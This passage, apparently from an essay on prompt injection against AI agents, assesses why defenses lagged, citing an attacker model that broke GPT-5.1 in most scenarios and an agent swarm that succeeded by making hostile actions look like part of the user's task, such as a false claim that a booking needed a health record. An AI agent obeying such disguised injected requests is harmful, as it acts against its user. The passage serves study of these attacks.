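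The separation explanation predicted that attack success rates would fall, level off above zero, and rise again with a stronger attacker, as happened with Gemini. But neither it nor the inseparability theorem establishes how low the rates can go, and people who argued that training could not make models much safer were wrong. A model that fails once in 500 attempts still has no security guarantee, but it is much safer than GPT-5.1, which GPT-Red broke in 84% of scenarios.

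Argon's agents often succeeded by making an action look like part of the user's task, so the swarm's best attacks are also not clear cases of a model confusing data with instructions. An agent has to use what it reads to decide what to do next, so a model that knew where every word came from might still have believed a false claim that the booking required a health record. This is closer to the problem Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described, in which an outside request looks legitimate. The results also fit the general fragility explanation, since the swarm kept searching until an attack worked.

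### Money that came late

OpenAI had known of prompt injection since May 2022. By its own account, it spent the six months before July 2026 training increasingly strong attackers, with the largest run at the end of that period. If the commercial explanation is right, defenses inside the model should improve greatly wherever a company pays for the work, and they did. The timing also looks bad for OpenAI, because researchers had been using language models to attack other language models since 2022, long before OpenAI did so on this scale.

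Part of the delay may have been technical. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and the swarm study suggests that only a very capable attacker exposes the weaknesses of a very capable model. OpenAI could not have built either in 2023. It could still have trained attackers against defenders on a smaller scale with the models of that time, but it is unclear how much that would have helped.

The profit motive also helps explain the spending on security. An agent that reads its owner's email all day is hard to sell if any stranger can take it over, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fund GPT-Red once it planned products like dots. Competition may have led companies to rush out vulnerable agents and later to fund much of the work of fixing them.

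The late spending therefore supports the commercial explanation for why people used agents that were easier to attack than necessary for so long. That explanation does much less to account for the lack of a complete fix, because OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on a major stage of training a commercial model and still launched dots with known weaknesses and with rules that make them stop and ask the user.
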